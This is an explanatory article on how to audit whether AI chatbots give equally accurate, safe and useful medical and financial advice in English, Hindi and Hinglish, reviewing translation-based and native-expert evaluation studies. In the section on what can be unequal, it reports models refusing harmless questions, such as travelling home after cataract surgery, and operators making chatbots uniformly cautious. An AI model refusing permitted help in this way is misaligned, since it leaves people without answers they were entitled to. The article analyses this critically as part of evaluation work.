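# How to test whether AI gives equally good medical and financial advice in every language

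## What equally good advice means, and why there is no common answer key

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about medicines and money in dozens of languages. They learned mostly from English text, and since 2023 researchers have repeatedly found that their answers are worse in some other languages. An auditor checking a model for fairness between languages wants to know whether its advice in one language is as accurate, safe and useful as its advice in another. The *language gap* is the difference between two languages on a stated measure of quality. It is hard to measure because most of the questions people ask a chatbot have no agreed set of correct answers in every language.

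An invented helpline in India, similar to services that exist, has an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines and savings. People write to it in English, in Hindi in Devanagari script, and in Hindi typed in Latin letters with English words mixed in. Mixing languages in one message or conversation is called *code-switching*, and a language written in Latin letters instead of its usual script is called *romanised text*. The Hindi-English mixture is commonly called Hinglish. One woman asks whether a painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. A man asks whether to withdraw a fixed deposit, money locked up at a bank for a set term, early to pay off a loan. The operator wants to announce that the assistant serves all three groups equally well.

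To back that announcement, an auditor would want several hundred questions, each worded as real callers would word it in each of the three forms. Each question would need a *reference answer*, which is an answer that experts accept as correct and that the auditor uses to score the assistant's. Experts would have to vouch for the reference answers in all three forms, not only in English, which would make the set a *parallel ground truth*. The auditor would also have to mark equally strictly in every form. The closest existing sets all fall short in some way.

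### Why the answer key is missing

Part of the trouble is finding qualified people to judge the answers. For *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) searched crowd-work platforms, Reddit, LinkedIn and mailing lists for medical experts to check chatbot answers in four languages. They wanted three experts for each batch of answers but found two for Chinese and one for Hindi, which about 8 percent of the world's people use. Mohit Chandra, who co-led the study, told Scientific American (*Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*) that most medical education is in English even in countries where most people speak something else. A doctor in Delhi may therefore be a poor judge of how a clinical explanation ought to read in Hindi. The auditor needs a *native expert*, a qualified professional who practises in the language and place concerned.

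A team with enough money and time can get further. *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test with 1,000 items in each of nine languages, though Hindi is not among them. It took 23 physicians and other medical experts two years, and two bilingual experts reviewed every translated item.

The shortage is usually worst for a *low-resource language*, one with little digital text for training and testing AI systems. The label is only a rough guide to how accurate models will be. *HealMed* classes Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu, but only 5.9 points lower in Thai, about the same as in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5).

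On the savings side, there is plenty of Hindi material. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 52,494 English and 21,672 Hindi questions from Indian exams in finance, law, farming and Ayurveda, the traditional Indian medicine. Models generally scored higher in English, but the English and Hindi questions differ, so the gap combines the effect of language with any difference in difficulty between the two sets. More than nine in ten questions are multiple choice, and the two largest finance topics are problem solving and mathematics, so a model could do well on all of them and still give the man with the fixed deposit bad advice.

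OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that has the same problem for a different reason. For this test, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions about culture and everyday life directly in 12 languages, including Hinglish. Writing the questions natively makes them more realistic, but it also means they share no answer key. Because the questions differ between languages, OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages.

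Even a full panel of experts would not always agree on one answer key, because clinical guidelines, available drugs, taxes and deposit rules differ between countries. The helpline's auditor mostly avoids this problem because all the callers live in India, but a model that learned from foreign text may still answer with another country's rules.

The way people phrase their questions also matters. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 questions that cataract patients and their attendants had sent to an Indian hospital's chatbot. One person asked how long to avoid "saving" after surgery, meaning shaving. The reference answer was that shaving is fine but that the patient should not shampoo for 15 days. One model replied that the patient "should not be saved for more than 15 days". Another question, in English, used the Hindi word *karwat* (turning over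 in one's sleep) and got advice about when to start cooking again. Most models handled ordinary Hinglish. Translating a list of clean English questions would not have produced either of the two that were misunderstood.

The hospital data are the closest match here to the helpline, but they are a weak basis for judging AI answers in Hindi. Of the 749 questions, 666 were in English and 19 in Hindi. Gumma and colleagues kept only questions for which doctors had approved a draft answer by the model GPT-4 without edits, so the test left out questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They also counted romanised and mixed-language messages under the dominant language of each message instead of separately. They found that factual correctness was generally lower for questions in Indian languages, but they say the non-English results are not definitive.

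The script a user types in can determine whether they get an answer. *CataractBot* (2024), a study of an Indian chatbot for cataract patients, reports that the bot could not handle Indian languages typed in Latin script and told those users they seemed to be writing in the wrong language. But it correctly answered a user who asked what to do about pain after the operation in a romanised mix of Hindi and English.

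### What can be unequal

"Equally good" covers several qualities, and a system can be consistent across languages on one but not on another. Factual accuracy is whether the statements are true. Harmful errors are false or missing statements that could hurt someone who acted on the answer, such as a wrong maximum dose but not a wrong approval date. An answer can also be true but incomplete, as when it confirms that the painkiller relieves pain but leaves out the blood-pressure tablets. Clarity is whether the caller can understand and use the answer. Refusals are cases where the assistant gives no substantive answer. Fit to the country is whether the caller can use the drugs, laws, banks and emergency numbers it mentions.

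In practice, a model's answers can be much worse on some of these than on others. *HealMed* put open-ended medical questions to ten models and had an *automated judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers, rate the replies. In Zulu, 64.2 percent of replies had problems with medical terminology, 52.7 percent had major problems of fluency, and 22.5 percent received a low safety score. In every group of languages, fewer than 3 percent of answers were unsuited to the patient's population. An auditor who checked only safety would have missed most of the problems with the Zulu answers, while fluency scores alone would have given little idea of how dangerous they were. Explicit refusals were rare. The older model GPT-4o refused none of the English questions, 1.5 percent of the Swahili ones and 2 percent of the Zulu ones, and three other models almost never refused in any language.

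Declining to answer is sometimes right, so a refusal rate alone does not separate good refusals from bad ones. One patient in the hospital data asked about taking a heart medicine after surgery. The hospital's documents did not mention the drug, and in the answer the doctors approved, the chatbot said it did not know and told the patient to book a consultation. Gumma and colleagues report that about half the models also declined, while some approved the tablet. About half also refused a question about travelling back to one's "native place", the Indian English term for a home town or village, and there the refusal only deprived the patient of an answer.

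### Parity and floor

Once the auditor has chosen a measure, they can apply two standards to it. *Parity* requires equal quality across languages, while a *floor* requires a set minimum in each. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) uses the strictest form of parity. It takes the idea of "linguistic fairness" from Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) and defines it as zero variance across language-specific losses. A loss measures how badly a model does on text it has not seen, so a model meets this definition if its loss is exactly the same in every language, even if it does badly in all of them.

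Suppose native experts rate 100 of the helpline's answers in each form as acceptable or not. The operator sets the floor at 90 and counts scores within 3 points of each other as equal. (How wide that margin may be, and how many answers it takes to test it, is a statistical question.)

| Assistant | English | Hindi | Hinglish | Parity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 92 | 91 | fails | passes |
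| B | 97 | 85 | 84 | fails | fails |
| B, after the operator weakens the English answers | 86 | 85 | 84 | passes | fails |

In the last row, the operator achieves parity by giving 11 in every 100 English speakers a worse answer, without giving any Hindi speaker a better one.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can first move borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once further moves would cause too many false alarms, they can close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The two groups' rates of missed cases then match, but more white patients have undetected cancer.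 They also ran two widely used fairness toolkits on standard examples and found that both reached equality partly by making the better-served group worse off. This happens because a parity rule requires two numbers to match without fixing the level at which they match, and changing the least certain cases in both groups usually reduces overall accuracy the least.

An operator can do something similar to flipping risk labels by making a chatbot more cautious. Telling everyone, in every language, to ask a doctor removes the language gap, but it also removes most of the advice.

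Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a floor, which they call a "minimum rate constraint". Every group must reach a minimum level, and a loss to one group is tolerable only where it is necessary to help another. For harmful errors this seems right, because a wrong dose hurts a Hindi speaker just as much if English speakers also receive wrong doses. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and a floor doesn't limit differences above it. If assistant A improved to 99 in English and stayed at 91 in Hinglish, it would still pass, while a Hinglish caller would be nine times as likely as an English one to get an unacceptable answer. Mittelstadt and colleagues value parity measures as a warning sign, but they object to using them to choose which system to deploy, and to reports that give only the gap and so hide whether any group was made worse off. The helpline's auditor should publish the score for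 each language as well as the difference.

### How the question arose

Much of the public attention to the problem goes back to *Better to Ask in English*, which tested models that are now long out of date. Jin, Chandra and their colleagues at Georgia Tech released it as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it at the Web Conference in Singapore in May 2024. They used their framework, XLingEval, to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a smaller medical model, MedAlpaca, in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They took 2,070 health questions with reference answers from three English collections, translated them by machine, and assessed the models' answers for correctness, consistency and verifiability.

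GPT-3.5 answered each question, then judged the correctness of its own answer by comparing it with the reference answer and choosing one of four labels. The label totals across the three collections were as follows.

| GPT-3.5's answer, against the reference answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
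| Neither contradictory nor similar | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English, but they still made up only about 5 percent of Hindi answers. The larger loss was in completeness. The 18 percent fall in correctness outside English in Georgia Tech's headline is the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers in the table's top row, so it reflects completeness more than accuracy.

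The marking is also open to doubt because GPT-3.5 graded its own answers. Medical experts checked 103 answers per language and agreed with its labels about 94 percent of the time in English, 95 percent in Spanish, 84 percent in Hindi and 78 percent in Chinese. Hindi had only one expert. The experts saw the model's label and reasoning before deciding, which probably raised agreement. Arun Thirunavukarasu, an Oxford ophthalmologist outside the study, told Scientific American that he wondered how far human and AI evaluators agree. The direction of the result seems reliable enough, but its exact size is less certain.

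Consistency meant how similar a model's answers were when it was asked the same question ten times in one language. This differs from *cross-language consistency*, which is whether a system gives answers of the same substance in two languages. Two-word phrases overlapped about half as much in Hindi as in English, but on one of the collections a measure of similarity in meaning was only 3 percent lower, so the Hindi answers varied far more in wording than in content. For verifiability, the model judged whether a given answer to a question was right. On the largest collection, with the model's randomness setting at 1.0, it scored 0.85 out of 1 in English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi.

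The best models have since improved a lot. *HealMed* tested models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download and run, and 13.6 to 20.8 points for three specialised medical models. So the gap depends a good deal on which model the helpline's operator has chosen. We can't tell from these scores whether callers who write in Hindi or Hinglish would get equally good advice, especially if they ask about savings.

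Auditors have found three main ways to work without a common answer key. They can translate questions that already have trusted reference answers and use the same answers in every language. They can have native experts write questions in each language and judge the replies by local standards. Or they can ask the system the same question in two languages and compare the two replies without a reference answer.

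## Translating the questions and keeping the answer fixed

Translation gets around the missing answer key by borrowing one, usually from an English test, and scoring the replies in every language against it.

Keeping the answer fixed makes sense for much of medicine, because the evidence on how a drug acts does not depend on language. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of many blood-pressure tablets whether the helpline's caller asks about it in English or in Hindi. If the assistant warns her in one language but not the other, the auditor can call the second answer worse without finding a panel of Hindi-speaking doctors to write a new reference answer. The same approach works for financial questions that only need arithmetic, such as what a deposit earns at 7 percent over three years.

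Asking the same questions also makes for a fairer comparison than *BhashaBench V1* allows, with its different English and Hindi questions. With a translated set, the auditor can put the two replies to each question side by side and read the cases where only the English reply was right. (This assumes that the translated question is as hard as the original, which statistical tests can check.)

The method is also practical to repeat in many languages. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, put 9,670 test questions to 56 models in 12 languages, five times each, and collected more than 32 million replies, far too many for a panel of doctors to mark.

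### From an English question to a score

The first step is to choose questions and remove bad ones. Yang and colleagues began with 49,147 items from 11 existing medical datasets and removed 3,222 that were incomplete, jumbled or only loosely medical. Their test questions come from six of the datasets, four of which are multiple choice. In the other two, BioNLI and MedNLI, a model must identify how a statement relates to a medical passage, for example whether the statement contradicts the passage.

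They then translated in three stages. First, software picked out the medical terms and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs, and a language model used those entries to draft a translation. In the second stage a model criticised the draft, and in the third a model rewrote it. Medical experts had compared several translators, including Google Translate and DeepL, and preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team later switched to Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which is also one of the 56 models they tested. The dictionary covers only eight languages, all high-resource, so the translations into Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu didn't use it.

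A long-standing way to check a translation is *back-translation*, in which someone translates the Hindi version back into English and the auditor compares the result with the original. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, did this by machine. They tested seven models in 21 languages on 1,975 health claims that British and EU regulators allow on food, such as the claim that calcium is needed for normal bones. One of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also translated the claims in both directions. Another model then rated how closely each back-translation matched the original in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.91, and no language fell below 0.87.

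Native speakers with medical training can read the translations instead. Yang and colleagues had two experts per language rate 300 items in each of six languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.93 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. The two Yoruba experts put a translation's accuracy in the same broad band (good, middling or poor) only 53 percent of the time. The published ratings do not cover Wolof or Zulu.

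Next the auditor runs each question with instructions in the same language. A model may answer the same question differently on another day, so Yang and colleagues ran everything five times, and Garg and Fetzer took the majority verdict of three runs. If the reply is a letter or a yes or no, software can score it by comparing it with the inherited answer. Free-text replies need a human or an automated judge.

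### Why some gaps are large and others almost vanish

Researchers who follow this procedure have reported gaps ranging from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from the choice of languages. On BioNLI, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right answer 73 percent of the time in English, 67 percent in French, 61 percent in Swahili and 32 percent in Wolof, a West African language. Garg and Fetzer asked seven models whether the evidence supports each health claim. On average, the models were right about 97 percent of the time in English, 98 percent in Portuguese, 92 percent in Korean and 89 percent in Persian, and accuracy tended to fall as a language's grammar became less like that of English. An auditor who tests only French and Portuguese is therefore likely to miss the larger gaps.

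The choice of model matters too. On MedNLI, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 77 percent in English and 13 percent in Wolof. Guessing among the three options would have scored about 33 percent. Ignorance of medicine can't explain a score that far below chance, and many of the Wolof replies probably contained no usable choice. After Yang and colleagues trained the model further on translated medical questions, it scored 64 percent in Wolof. A model that can't follow a simple instruction in the caller's language is no use to her, but the operator would fix that problem differently from a gap in medical knowledge.

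At the other extreme, *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) found no overall gap between English and French in one of five models. The researchers wrote 180 short patient cases in French, which two physicians translated into English, checking each other's work. Each model had to give a diagnosis and explain its reasoning, and the same two physicians scored every reply out of 18. Four models did better in English. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, scored only 0.08 points higher in English, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.12 points lower to 0.27 higher.

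That is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because o3's median score was the maximum of 18 in both languages. Bazoge and colleagues acknowledge that a scale cannot show small differences when a model already scores near the top. They did find that o3 scored 0.89 points higher in English on cases that a doctor would solve by ruling out one possibility after another, though there were only 14 such cases.

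Their scores also show how much a model's lead in English depends on which parts of the reply the auditor marks. The table gives each model's lead as a percentage of the maximum score, for the whole reply and for two parts of it.

| Model | Whole reply | Final diagnosis | Considering other possible illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5.1 | 3.7 | 14 |
| BioMistral-7B | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3 |
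| GPT-4-Turbo | 2.7 | 2.0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 8 |
| o3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

On the final diagnosis, only Llama's lead was statistically clear. An auditor who marked only the diagnosis would have found no reliable difference between GPT-4-Turbo's English and French answers. But GPT-4-Turbo earned the mark for considering other illnesses 78 percent of the time in English and 65 percent in French. This matters because the helpline's caller reads the whole answer, and she may have an illness that the assistant fails to mention.

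This helps to explain the most reassuring result in the field, which comes from a study that scored only the diagnosis. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases in ten languages and asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. It put the right disease first in 19.9 percent of cases in English. In the other nine languages, the figure ranged from 16.9 percent (Japanese) to 20.6 percent (Dutch). A medical model, Meditron3-70B, put the right disease first in 15.4 percent of cases in English and in 13.4 to 16.9 percent in the other languages.

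The prompts were unusually easy to translate well. Each case was a list of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of the signs and symptoms of disease, and experts had already translated or approved every term. Of the 6,668 available cases, the team used only those whose terms all had translations in the nine other languages. Software inserted the terms into sentence templates that gave the patient's age and sex and listed what doctors had and had not observed. Physicians or medical researchers translated the templates, and the team reviewed 54 simulated cases in each language.

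The models also had to name the diseases in English, so neither had to write medical Turkish or Japanese. To test whether this mattered, Chimirri and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish, and found no consistent difference. They did not repeat the test in Japanese or Chinese, where Meditron3 sometimes ignored the request for English and software had more trouble recognising the diseases it named.

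All ten languages are well represented on the web, so the result is weak evidence about Swahili or Yoruba. The percentages also leave out cases in which GPT-4o gave no diagnosis. There was one such case in English, but 247 in Japanese, 108 in Turkish and 101 in German. Counting them as failures lowers the Japanese figure from 16.9 to 16.1 percent. The differences between languages were small, though unlikely to arise by chance. But GPT-4o's first guess was wrong about four times in five in every language, so its accuracy was below any minimum a hospital would set.

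Some reported gaps depend on the form of the answer key. Every claim in Garg and Fetzer's multilingual test is true, so a model that always answered "supported" would score 100 percent. The models could have scored lower in Persian because they were more sceptical in that language, and higher in Portuguese than in English because they accepted claims more readily. The obvious fix is to add false claims and report separately how often models reject true claims and accept false ones. On BioNLI, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50 percent in English and 71 percent in Yoruba. It is unlikely to read Yoruba better than English, so it probably favoured one answer when it was unsure, and that answer happened to be right most of the time.

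The choice of grader can matter as much. Yang and colleagues also tested free-text advice, using 30 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Two models answered in six languages, and these are their average scores out of 1.

| Language | Who marked | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
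| French | two experts | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | two experts | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Korean | two experts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | two experts | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Yoruba | two experts | 0.54 | 0.61 |

English scored lowest for both models. Yang and colleagues take the variation as a sign that language gaps persist in open-ended advice, but an automated judge marked the English replies and human experts marked the rest, so the English scores cannot be compared with the others. Even the French and Korean scores may differ because one pair of experts was stricter. Bazoge and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same two physicians mark both English and French, which would be much harder to do with six languages.

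### Where translation goes wrong, and the repairs

The simplest failure is a mistranslated term. One question in Yang and colleagues' dataset describes a six-month-old with seizures and a "prominent jaw". In the Swahili version the baby has *taya iliyovimba*, a swollen jaw, which might make a doctor think of an infection. The Swahili reference answer mentions *taya inayojitokeza*, a protruding jaw, so it no longer matches the question. This item was for training models, not testing them, but the same procedure produced the test questions.

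Defenders of the method can show that mistranslation does not explain every gap by starting from a language other than English. Bazoge and colleagues wrote their cases in French, so errors in translation should have lowered the English scores, but four of the five models still did better in English. HeadQA, one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, consists of Spanish exam questions. Qwen3-8B got 81 percent of them right in English translation and 75 percent in the original Spanish.

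Still, Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps among the high-resource languages when the original questions were in Spanish than when they were in English. Some of the English lead on English datasets may therefore arise because only the English version was not translated. In Yoruba, where experts rated the translations 3.74 out of 5, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the translation. An auditor could find out by having native experts approve or correct every item, as *HealMed* did, and then checking whether the gap shrinks.

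Back-translation alone would not show that a translation is good, because even a bad translation can produce a back-translation that matches the original. Suppose a translator renders "heartburn" word for word in Hindi as *dil ki jalan*, a burning of the heart. Hindi speakers with acid reflux say *seene mein jalan*, a burning in the chest. A model may well translate the literal phrase back as "heartburn", and the auditor sees a match. The risk is greatest when one model does both translations, as GPT-4o-mini did for Garg and Fetzer. They repeated the test with a Google model and got nearly the same similarity score, 0.92, but a second model can also translate too literally and still recover the original English.

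An average similarity score is also unreliable because changing one word in a long sentence barely moves it, even if that word is "not". It is safer to give the return translation to someone who has not seen the original. Better still, an expert who is a native Hindi speaker can read only the Hindi and say what the caller is asking.

Translators also correct faults in the source text. BioNLI includes true scientific conclusions altered to make them false. One altered sentence describes plasmin (an enzyme that breaks down blood clots) forming "from AKT-induced", with no noun to follow. The expected answer is that this sentence contradicts the passage it is supposed to summarise, which never mentions AKT. The French and German translations supply the missing noun, "plasminogen", which is what the passage is about, so they read more smoothly than the English and the fault is harder to spot.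 GPT-5 scored 73 percent on BioNLI in English and 58 percent in French, and corrections of this kind could account for some of the difference.

Tidied questions are more likely to overstate the assistant's performance when its users are ordinary people. A parent who writes to the helpline will say that the baby's head looks small, while the rare-disease prompts use the clinical term and contain no slips like "saving" for "shaving". To fix this, native speakers can rewrite each question as they would type it, in Hindi or in Hinglish, and an expert can confirm that the reference answer still fits. This costs more than machine translation, but it keeps the shared answer key.

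Foreign words and products are another sign that a question was translated. The Yoruba version of that same BioNLI passage leaves "intermediate purity plasminogen", "synthetic polypeptide" and "plasmin autodigestion" in English. A model can rely on those words, so the test measures something easier than reading Yoruba. Yang and colleagues told their translator to keep most clinical terms as they were and not to convert units or currencies. This avoids conversion errors, but it can also leave an Indian caller asking about a price in dollars.

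An auditor can replace details such as drug names with local ones. American exam questions use "acetaminophen", Indian doctors say "paracetamol", and many patients know the drug only by a brand name such as Crocin. Someone who knows the local market has to make the swap, because products with similar names may contain different drugs or doses, which would make the original answer wrong.

The hardest problem to fix is an answer key that reflects one country's practice. Garg and Fetzer count a claim as "supported" if a British or EU regulator has authorised it, and they scored replies in Hindi and Persian against those decisions. They note that their test leaves out culturally specific remedies. The key's origin hardly matters for a claim about calcium and bones, but it would matter a great deal for an American question about withdrawing money from a 401(k), a US retirement account, to pay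 off a loan. The answer depends on American tax penalties, so even a perfect Hindi translation would test whether the assistant can explain US tax law in Hindi.

Defenders of this method would keep only the questions whose answers hold in every country concerned and ask native experts to remove the rest, though experts will sometimes disagree about which to remove. The remaining questions are a sound test of drug interactions, warning signs and arithmetic. But this filter also removes the question about the man with the fixed deposit, because its answer depends on his bank's penalty for early withdrawal and on Indian tax.

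## Having native experts write the questions and judge the answers

A financial adviser who works in India could put the fixed-deposit question back into the test. She would know the bank penalties, the tax rules and what the man is probably paying on his loan, so she could write down what a good answer must cover and mark the assistant's replies herself. The auditor would no longer need an answer that holds in every country, because the people writing and marking the test would work where the callers live.

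Native speakers also know what people in their community ask. To test health chatbots, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam write questions they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). One asked what to do when the older women at home say a baby should breastfeed straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. Another asked about a friend's claim that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. An American doctor could not easily judge answers to the first question, because a good answer depends on what Indian hospitals do and what the family will accept.

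### Good local answers marked by foreign criteria

The clearest examples of what goes wrong without local judges come from Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that the Mumbai charity Myna Mahila Foundation built for women in an underserved community. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. The study found 637 conversations about sexual and reproductive health and used the 330 that had only a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these. It didn't answer the other 86, mainly because they mentioned places outside its knowledge base or needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnostic codes.

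Each HealthBench conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth −10 to +10 points, and an automated judge decides which ones an answer meets. Myna Bolo's scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of its answers highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, read the answers and criteria to find out why. These are six of the seven cases they published.

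| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the criterion required |
|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | India has no law against it; a shawl gives privacy | A statement that US law protects it |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret and a few others, well cooked | A list of high-mercury fish to avoid, such as king mackerel and tilefish |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees at a shop | Insurance often covers it; up to $1,300 without |
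| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees a cycle | Estimates for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa |
| My period is two weeks late. Is this normal? | Common causes; think about a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | Advice to take a test if sexually active |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on bleeding for 48 hours | Advice for a woman aged 48 |

A woman in Mumbai doesn't need an answer about coils to cover American insurance. The answer about the late period is deliberately indirect because, as Dey and colleagues explain, premarital sex is taboo for many of the chatbot's users. It tells the woman about a pregnancy test without presuming that she has had sex.

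Some of the low scores are easier to defend. A list of fish to avoid would help a pregnant woman in India too, if it named fish she can buy there. In the seventh case, a 28-year-old who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed and cried every day, and asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo told her that her feelings were normal, suggested turmeric milk, herbal tea and breathing exercises, and advised seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings did not go away. The criterion required examples of prescription drugs, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that she could not get these without a prescription and that the chatbot's designers wanted it to leave medication to doctors. This objection is fair, but a doctor in Mumbai might still mark the answer down for suggesting that she wait before seeking help for possible postnatal depression.

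Dey and colleagues show that foreign criteria can penalise good answers, but they do not report how many of the 244 answers this affected. Both reviewers were co-authors working with the charity that built the chatbot. The study tested only English answers, although Myna Bolo also works in Hindi, Hinglish and Marathi, so its results do not measure a language gap. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that the study also did not test how well the answers served the women who received them.

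*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations between patients and chatbots, and their 1,022 grading criteria, for Japan. A language model translated the criteria and then proposed changes, citing Japanese sources. Five specialists accepted, rewrote or deleted each proposal, and two other physicians checked the result. The changes replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119 and American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. One criterion penalised a false statement about a cough syrup's ingredients. If the team had only replaced the syrup's name with that of a Japanese product, the criterion would have penalised a true statement.

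Hisada and colleagues then graded the same answers, from 18 models, against both the translated criteria and the adapted ones. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3 percent when answers were graded again with the same wording. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same. An auditor in Japan could therefore use translated criteria to choose between models, but would often misjudge whether a particular answer suits a Japanese patient.

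This method also takes fairly little of the experts' time. The specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7 percent of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4 percent from scratch. A specialist who starts from a draft may overlook what it leaves out, which is one reason for the extra reviewers. However, two physicians in the same country, independently judging the same answer in the same language, agreed on whether it met a criterion only 75.6 percent of the time.

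### Who writes and who marks

Auditors can divide the work among experts in several ways, and the choice affects whether they can compare languages. OpenAI's IndQA uses different questions in each language and gives local experts the most control. They write the questions, the weighted criteria and the ideal answers, though a model grades the responses. But OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably, so the scores measure how well models handle hard questions, not how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

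To compare languages directly, specialists can agree on one set of questions. *Multi-OphthaLingua* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this for eye medicine, with 1,184 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Ophthalmologists wrote the questions in Portuguese, drawing on Brazil's specialist exams, and aimed for answers that hold in every region. The team then translated the questions by hand into English, Spanish, Filipino, Mandarin, French and Hindi, although Bui and colleagues describe them as written in parallel. Native-speaking ophthalmologists reviewed every question and answer.

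GPT-4, now an old model, got 63.4 percent right in English, 65.2 percent in Spanish, 51.8 percent in Filipino and 50.6 percent in Hindi. Ophthalmologists also read the models' reasoning and found mistakes that the scores did not show. The Filipino word *namamaga* can mean "swollen" or "inflamed", and GPT-3.5 always took it as "swollen". The difference matters when a doctor suspects uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye.

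Multi-OphthaLingua is a careful translation with expert review. To write questions in parallel instead, specialists would start from a clinical fact, such as the interaction between ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. A doctor who practises in Hindi and one who practises in English would each write a question that a patient might ask about it. Both questions would sound natural and share a reference answer, but one might be harder than the other.

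Hamna and colleagues used no reference answers. They say that writing them would take too much expert time, and that many of the questions depend too much on a person's circumstances to have a single right answer. They first asked five Indian health organisations what people want to know and what a good reply looks like. Fifteen people then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each of three languages, and 23 native speakers rated three models' answers. The raters marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining why.

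The raters were ordinary chatbot users, so "accurate" meant that an answer seemed trustworthy and correct to someone with general knowledge. One question was whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and a rater who already believes they do might well mark a false answer as accurate. Ratings like these are good evidence of whether people find an answer clear and useful, but weak evidence of whether it is safe. And since each language had its own questions, the ratings can't be used to measure the size of the gap between languages.

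AfriMed-QA, a pan-African collection of medical questions from 2025, drew on both users and medical experts, but Hamna and colleagues note that it is limited to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Africa Health Check, another test from the same year, found that medical models default to Western treatments even where local health systems would prescribe something else, according to Bui and colleagues. Local experts can say which remedies people use, but a remedy's popularity does not show that it works. Experts may also disagree about whether answers should adapt to culture, as doctors did in a survey of 348 professionals by Bui and colleagues.

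### The same experts for both languages

When the same bilingual experts rate answers in both languages, a strict rater is strict with both. For *Lost in Translation?* (2026), Suvarnakar, Singh and colleagues recruited twelve gastroenterologists fluent in English and Spanish, each with more than 15 years' experience. The researchers wrote 14 patient questions based on popular American Google searches, such as how to prepare for a colonoscopy. Two translators independently translated the questions into Spanish, and a third expert reviewed the translations. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered each question once in each language. Every doctor rated all 28 answers for accuracy from 1 to 10, using the guidelines of leading professional societies such as the American College of Gastroenterology, which produced 336 ratings.

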